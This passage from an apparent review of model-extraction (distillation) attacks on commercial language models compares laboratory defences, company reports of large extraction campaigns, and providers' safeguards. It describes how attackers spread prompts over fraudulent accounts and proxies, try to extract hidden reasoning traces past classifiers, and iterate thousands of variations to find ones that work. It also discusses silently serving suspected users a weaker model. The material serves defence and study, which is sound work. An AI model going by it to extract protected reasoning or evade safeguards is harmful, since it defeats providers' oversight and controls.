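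|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Mild paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
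| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

The maths test has 500 problems, so chance could produce a difference of about 6 points between two clones. Removing the reasoning was the only change that affected maths scores by more than that, and no change clearly affected programming. Jiang suggests that code contains its own reasoning, so a clone can learn from it without an explanation.

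Random wrong answers hurt users far more than they hurt the clone. At an error rate of 30 per cent, the victim model's maths score fell by 23.5 per cent and the clone's by less than 2 per cent. Paraphrasing also gave too little protection to justify the harm to users. It reduced the victim model's programming score by 9 to 12 per cent, probably because the paraphraser broke working code.

Removing the reasoning seems to be the only strong defence in the table, but its figures are hard to interpret. The victim model's maths accuracy fell from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent, although deleting the steps from a finished solution should not affect whether the final answer is correct. The procedure therefore probably also deleted or garbled many final answers, or left them in a form that the test could not read. The clone trained on the same damaged text, so neither its figure nor the victim's shows what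 happens when a provider hides the steps and returns the answer intact, as some commercial products do with reasoning traces.

The clones that Ma and colleagues trained on final answers alone are a cleaner test of that measure. They did very badly at maths, and users of the defended model would still have received correct results, without the explanations. As with rewritten solutions, an attacker can limit the damage by discarding the clone. Jiang notes that the clone that scored 31.4 per cent was worse at maths than its starting model was before any training.

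### The lifecycle benchmark

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* compares more elaborate defences and several ways of training a clone. To compare the attacks, it uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the victim model and gives each attacker 1,000 queries to train a clone from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy is the average over six tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Similarity is BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the clone's answers with the victim model's. Identical answers score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0 or slightly less.

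| Attack | How it works | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Sends ordinary prompts and trains on the answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Puts ordinary prompts into templates and keeps only the bare answer | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| LoRD | Compares the victim model's answers with the clone's own attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| SODA | Trains the clone to prefer the victim model's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
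| GAD | Trains the clone to fool a network that tells the two models' answers apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |
| QEDKS | Generates its own questions and follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 |

Model Leeching produced one of the most accurate clones, but also the one least similar to the target model, so it would suit an attacker who wants a working product better than one who wants a clone for reconnaissance. The more complicated training methods, LoRD and GAD, did worse than simply training on the target's answers.

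More queries hardly improved accuracy. SeqKD clones scored 60.7 per cent with 100 queries and 60.5 per cent with 10,000, and with 10,000 their answers became repetitive and much less similar to the victim model's. Most of the accuracy in these experiments probably came from the starting model, so a defence could do little to reduce it.

The benchmark then tested ADS, DOGe and trace rewriting against three of the attacks, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the victim model and Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model. The first row of the table gives clone accuracy without a defence, and the other rows give the change in percentage points under each defence.

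| Defence | SeqKD clone | QEDKS clone | SODA clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| ADS | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Trace rewriting was the only defence that lowered the clone's accuracy under all three attacks, but by less than a point each time, which could be chance. ADS lowered the QEDKS clone's accuracy by 3.5 points and made its answers less similar to the victim model's, but had little effect on the other clones. DOGe lowered the SeqKD clone's accuracy by about a point and slightly raised the QEDKS clone's. The benchmark did not measure how the altered answers affected users, so its results can't show whether even these small effects would justify any harm to users.

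It also tested three watermarks, which are meant to identify a clone rather than weaken it. The clones' accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points, and in most cases the watermark was not clearly detectable after training. A tenth defence, which tries to recognise clones by comparing models' answers, ranked an unrelated model above a real clone in 10 of 12 comparisons.

In one result from the watermark tests, translating the answers into French and back to clean them up before training lowered the accuracy of SeqKD clones from 56–60 per cent to 49–51 per cent. Careless rewriting can therefore reduce a clone's accuracy more than any of the three defences in the table does.

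### Why the results disagree

Trace rewriting lowered clones' scores by up to 61 points in Ma and colleagues' experiments but by less than one point in the benchmark. Differences between the set-ups could explain most of this gap.

Ma and colleagues' attacker sent about 5,200 GSM8K problems to copy a single skill. The benchmark's attacker sent 1,000 prompts on all subjects, about 20 of them from GSM8K. The benchmark also trained its SeqKD clone much less, with about 31 updates compared with about 650 in Ma and colleagues' experiments, and at a learning rate 25 times smaller. Text that teaches a clone bad habits has little effect if the clone barely trains on it. ADS had its largest effect against QEDKS, which trained its clone more heavily than SeqKD did.

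The tests differ too. Ma and colleagues asked clones to write out solutions. Five of the benchmark's six tests are multiple-choice, scored by which option the clone assigned the highest probability, with no written reasoning. A clone could lose much of its ability to reason step by step and still do well on those five.

Jiang's results also seem to conflict with Ma and colleagues' on whether rewritten text keeps its value for training. Jiang concluded that a paraphrase with the same meaning does, but Ma and colleagues' rewritten solutions lost nearly all of that value while keeping the final answer. Jiang's paraphraser had no instruction to harm a clone, whereas Ma and colleagues searched for an instruction that did. They also used a much larger rewriter and trained smaller clones. In experiments on image classifiers, targeted changes to the probabilities likewise harmed clones more than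 random changes did.

None of these experiments has combined the three conditions that should worry a provider most: thousands of ordinary prompts on the skill the attacker wants, thorough training, and a capable model to turn the returned text back into plain steps.

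## Reports from companies that run deployed models

Companies that sell access to large language models have accused other AI developers of copying their models, often by sending ordinary-looking prompts in far greater numbers than any laboratory test on text has used. The accused developers train their own models, so they have the means to train a clone thoroughly.

In February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria,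 which produces scores for training a model rather than text for it to imitate.

Other American companies have made similar reports. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and get around OpenAI's access restrictions.

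### Ordinary prompts in unusual numbers

Anthropic gives an example of the prompts it saw, in which Claude is told to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with real data and transparent reasoning. Any paying customer might ask for the same. Anthropic writes that a campaign can be recognized when variations on such a prompt, all targeting the same narrow skill, arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests.

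The attackers' prompts were more repetitive than users' prompts and covered fewer subjects, so the OOD assumption holds for the collection as a whole. It helps little when a detector classifies one prompt at a time, because the detector has little evidence of an attack until someone notices the repetition and writes a filter for it. The attacker can then reword the prompts.

Attackers can also disguise the pattern. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three developers used commercial proxies that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the attackers' requests with those of unrelated customers. This makes an account's traffic look more like a user's, which weakens detectors that pool an account's queries, such as the one in *D-ADD*.

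The NSA, CISA and FBI describe similar tactics in a joint warning to American developers, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and add that the attackers' systems automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs that the agencies recommend watching for, which include nonstop use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, coordinated accounts and sudden changes in identifying data. A provider can check for all of these without reading prompts.

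Companies can describe only the attacks they noticed, and they noticed many of them through volume, repetition and shared infrastructure. The reports therefore can't show how many attackers avoid these patterns. Someone who copied a narrow skill with a few thousand varied prompts from one account might never appear in the reports.

### Spreading the requests over many accounts

Anthropic's longer account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), describes activity by seven Chinese developers. The largest campaign, by Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Alibaba had presumably received most of the answers before the bans, so detecting extraction after the fact offers limited protection.

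At the end of September, OpenAI reported a campaign to extract its models' *protected reasoning*, the traces it withholds from users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern. It then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and says it had stopped the whole cluster by 28 July.

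Dividing the published totals shows how differently attackers spread their requests. The last column is an average calculated from the other three.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba to Claude, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 850 |
| Xiaomi to Claude | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot to Claude, relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |
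| July campaign against OpenAI, busiest two days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 | About 2 |

On its busiest day, an average Alibaba account sent a request about every 100 seconds over 24 hours. A simple cap on queries would have slowed it down. The averages for Xiaomi and Moonshot are no higher than those of many ordinary customers, and someone using a coding assistant can easily send more. A few accounts may have been much busier than average, and the OpenAI figure counts only the requests that matched the pattern. Still, the detector in *D-ADD* uses an account's last 16 or 32 queries, and an average account in the July campaign sent only about four matching requests in two days.

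The July campaign was thinly spread, but OpenAI noticed it because the requests tried to make the model reveal something it normally withholds, which few users ask for. In Anthropic's data-analysis example, by contrast, the requests were ordinary in content but highly repetitive. OpenAI gave no success rate for the July campaign, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* quotes its statement that the attempts were "not necessarily successful".

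### Real users' conversations as training data

Some of the queries that Anthropic describes came from people with real tasks. Moonshot's customers believed they were using its Kimi models, but Moonshot forwarded some of their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers using its models through coding tools, including Anthropic's own Claude Code. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, kept the conversations, and later sent them to Claude to collect new answers.

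These queries are close to in-distribution. People who ask Kimi to repair a program may differ somewhat from people who ask Claude, but their requests cover many of the same tasks. A detector that compares prompts with ordinary traffic would be unlikely to flag them, especially when they come from Anthropic's own coding tool. The provider therefore has to look for the proxy accounts that send them.

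Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. The transcripts came from people who had used Claude through third-party applications or routing services, which recorded the exchanges and sold them. The queries are in-distribution (ID) because Claude's users wrote them for their own purposes.

In this case the attacker sends no queries, so there is no hostile traffic to detect. A ban, a query cap or a higher price affects only the intermediary and its customers. False answers given to suspected attackers don't reach the buyer either, unless the provider suspects the intermediary. The provider's remaining option is to change the text that every user receives, for example by withholding the reasoning trace.

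A buyer can't choose the most informative queries or aim them at one skill, because the logs contain only what users happened to ask. Anthropic does not say how many exchanges SenseTime bought or how much they improved its models, so the importance of buying logs remains uncertain.

Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of setting up a proxy service through a shell company to collect users' exchanges with American models. Anthropic infers this purpose from the service's selection of models, which includes Anthropic's and OpenAI's but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. This is weaker evidence than finding purchased transcripts in a training pipeline.

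A provider can ban an intermediary network for reselling access or using stolen cards, without having to prove that anyone is training a clone. This helps against proxies with fraudulent accounts, but not against a legitimate application whose owner sells its logs.

### Attribution, replies and the quality of the clones

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence" by matching internet addresses, request data and infrastructure, in some cases with help from other companies. For Moonshot, request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic has published summaries of this evidence but not the underlying records, so outsiders have to rely on its judgement. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, accordingly described the 16 million interactions as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". She also noted that the companies allege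 a breach of contract, specifically of their terms of service.

OpenAI was more cautious about the July campaign. It attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot but said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to one group.

News coverage of these accusations includes few replies from the accused companies. In July 2026, before the September accusations, Moonshot denied that it had created its model Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

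Independent researchers have found some signs of copying, but no proof. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* describes their comparison of models on 90 questions. For certain prompts, Kimi K3's output closely resembled the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An American model called Inkling and a DeepSeek model showed no such resemblance to Claude Opus. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

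Distillation also happens outside China. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls it an industry-standard technique and its use on commercial models a long-standing grey area. Its American example is a court case in which a lawyer asked Elon Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Legitimate developers who train on another model's answers may send much the same prompts as an attacker, which makes intent hard to judge from the prompts alone.

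Unlike laboratory experiments, these reports don't compare a clone with its victim model. The suspected clones are large models that were also trained on other data, so their quality doesn't show how much they gained from copied answers. Anthropic writes that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

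### What the hidden reasoning adds

Both companies focus their defences on the reasoning trace. Their services hide the full trace from users but may show them a summary. In some cases, the services also return an encrypted copy of the trace, which the customer's program sends back with the next request.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how much a student model gains from a teacher's exact traces. OpenAI started every training run from the same pre-trained model. The baseline students learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see. Other students also learned from the teacher's exact traces. OpenAI then compared the students' skill at cybersecurity tasks.

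Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that students with exact traces generally did better after supervised fine-tuning, in which a student learns to reproduce examples. After OpenAI trained the students further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, the advantage persisted at higher inference budgets, when the students could do more computation per task. This wording suggests that the advantage was smaller or absent at lower budgets, so reinforcement learning may help a student without exact traces partly catch up.

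The study measures what the trace adds to the visible text, but it does not show that students without the trace learned little. OpenAI's baseline students had summaries and tool interactions as well as final answers, whereas Ma and colleagues trained their small clones on final answers alone. An attacker who never obtains a trace may still build a useful clone from the summaries and tool interactions.

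Hiding the trace also means that an attacker who wants it must get past a safeguard, and requests that try to do so usually differ from users' requests. This restores some of the difference that the OOD assumption relies on, but not for attackers who want only answers, since they can collect those with ordinary prompts.

### Anthropic's safeguards

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* summarises three groups of measures that Anthropic described on 12 October 2026. The measures control where reasoning data can go, block requests that try to extract it, and penalise accounts that keep trying.

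Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, describes limits on moving reasoning between conversations and accounts. When a customer's program sends back an encrypted reasoning trace, the interface returns an error if the earlier conversation has changed. On Claude Fable 5.1 and three smaller models, this rule covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers all accounts. On some models, only the account that received a trace, or a linked account, can use it later, so attackers can't simply carry their collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

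These rules also inconvenience honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by rewriting its earlier parts, which now causes an error. Developers can have the interface drop the affected traces, but the model then works without its earlier reasoning and may produce considerably more text, which the developers must pay for.

Anthropic built a two-stage system to stop harmful requests. The first classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second classifier, which is more accurate but uses more compute. The first classifier can tolerate more false alarms because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

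Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, about half of the flagged queries in the earlier base-rate example would be hostile, rather than 9 per cent. But a service with 50 million honest requests a month would still wrongly block 50,000 of them. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September in areas where its false-positive rate is that low. A few honest customers may therefore pay for answers they never receive.

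Anthropic also bans accounts, sometimes within two hours, and sets tighter usage limits for persistent offenders. It says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away significant revenue. Under these measures, attackers extracted between a tenth and a hundredth as many reasoning tokens as before, and on some days too few to measure.

The Straits Times presents this as a fall of about 90 to 99 per cent in the data harvested, but the measure it quotes from Anthropic counts only reasoning tokens. It leaves out attackers who train on Claude's ordinary answers or buy logs without reasoning traces. The figure also depends on how well Anthropic recognises extraction. If Anthropic counts with the same classifiers that block requests, extraction that evades them goes uncounted and the defence looks more effective than it is.

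A fall in extraction traffic on one company's platform does not mean an equal fall in copying overall. Attackers spread their traffic over Anthropic's own interface, cloud companies and other developers' models, and they can move to whichever is easiest. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic admits that it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade its defences, so the results provide little evidence about how those defences would perform against a determined attacker who adapts to them.

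### OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers

According to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI ran tests in which automated attackers tried to recover protected reasoning and adjusted their methods as they went. The attackers could see only what an ordinary customer sees. OpenAI combined the results from six attacking models.

| Reasoning the attackers tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
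|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI trained the new model to recognise and refuse extraction requests, put classifiers on its inputs and outputs, and limited the reuse of reasoning across conversations, models and organisations. Both the model and the safeguards differ in the comparison, so it does not show how much each safeguard contributes.

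Small success rates can still matter at the scale of the reported campaigns. If 0.2 per cent of single requests succeeded, a campaign of 151 million exchanges would yield about 300,000 traces, nearly 60 times the number of worked solutions that Ma and colleagues used to teach a small clone school maths. Bans would stop many of those requests, and IT之家 reports that OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. An attacker can also search for a method that works and then repeat it. Anthropic describes a developer that tried over 12,000 variations, most of which failed, and used the successful ones in a larger campaign. The attackers in OpenAI's test also adapted, but OpenAI chose them and set how long they had, and no outside group has reported repeating the test.

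### Giving suspected attackers a weaker model

A provider can answer suspicious requests with a less capable model. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's announcement, which said that Claude Opus 4.8 would handle any request that Fable's classifiers linked to distillation, cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry, and that users would be told each time.

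Adaptive Misinformation is a similar defense studied in the laboratory, but it sends suspicious queries to a model trained to give wrong answers. With Anthropic's approach, a user suspected by mistake still gets an honest answer from a good model, Opus 4.8. An attacker does too, and Opus 4.8 is itself worth copying. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used 273 fraudulent accounts to collect its reasoning traces.

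The dispute over hidden safeguards concerns a different group of requests, those about developing frontier language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Fable's system card, a technical document published with the model, described further safeguards for these requests that the announcement did not mention. Users received no notice when these safeguards applied. After researchers objected, Anthropic said on 11 June that flagged requests in this group would also visibly go to Opus 4.8. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Fable could also degrade answers to suspected distillation requests without notice. That conflicts with the announcement, and WinBuzzer may have confused the two sets of safeguards.

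The US agencies recommend the opposite of Anthropic's policy on notice. According to Help Net Security, the agencies advise providers to send suspected operators to less capable models without telling them. They also suggest limiting the depth of reasoning, or varying the style of answers while keeping the information correct. Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested style changes on small clones and found that a capable language model could undo the changes.

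Weakening answers secretly has an advantage, since an attacker who is notified can discard the weaker answers or switch to another model. Fable's safeguards against cybersecurity misuse, which are separate from those against distillation, degraded Zhipu's attempts to collect cybersecurity skills. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Opus 4.6 and to another company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

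Silently giving suspected attackers a weaker model's answers may not deceive a well-equipped attacker for long. NSA, CISA and FBI write that the accused companies try to detect countermeasures by evaluating the quality of the answers they collect. An ordinary customer suspected by mistake is much less likely to run such checks, and could keep relying on the weaker model's answers without knowing it.
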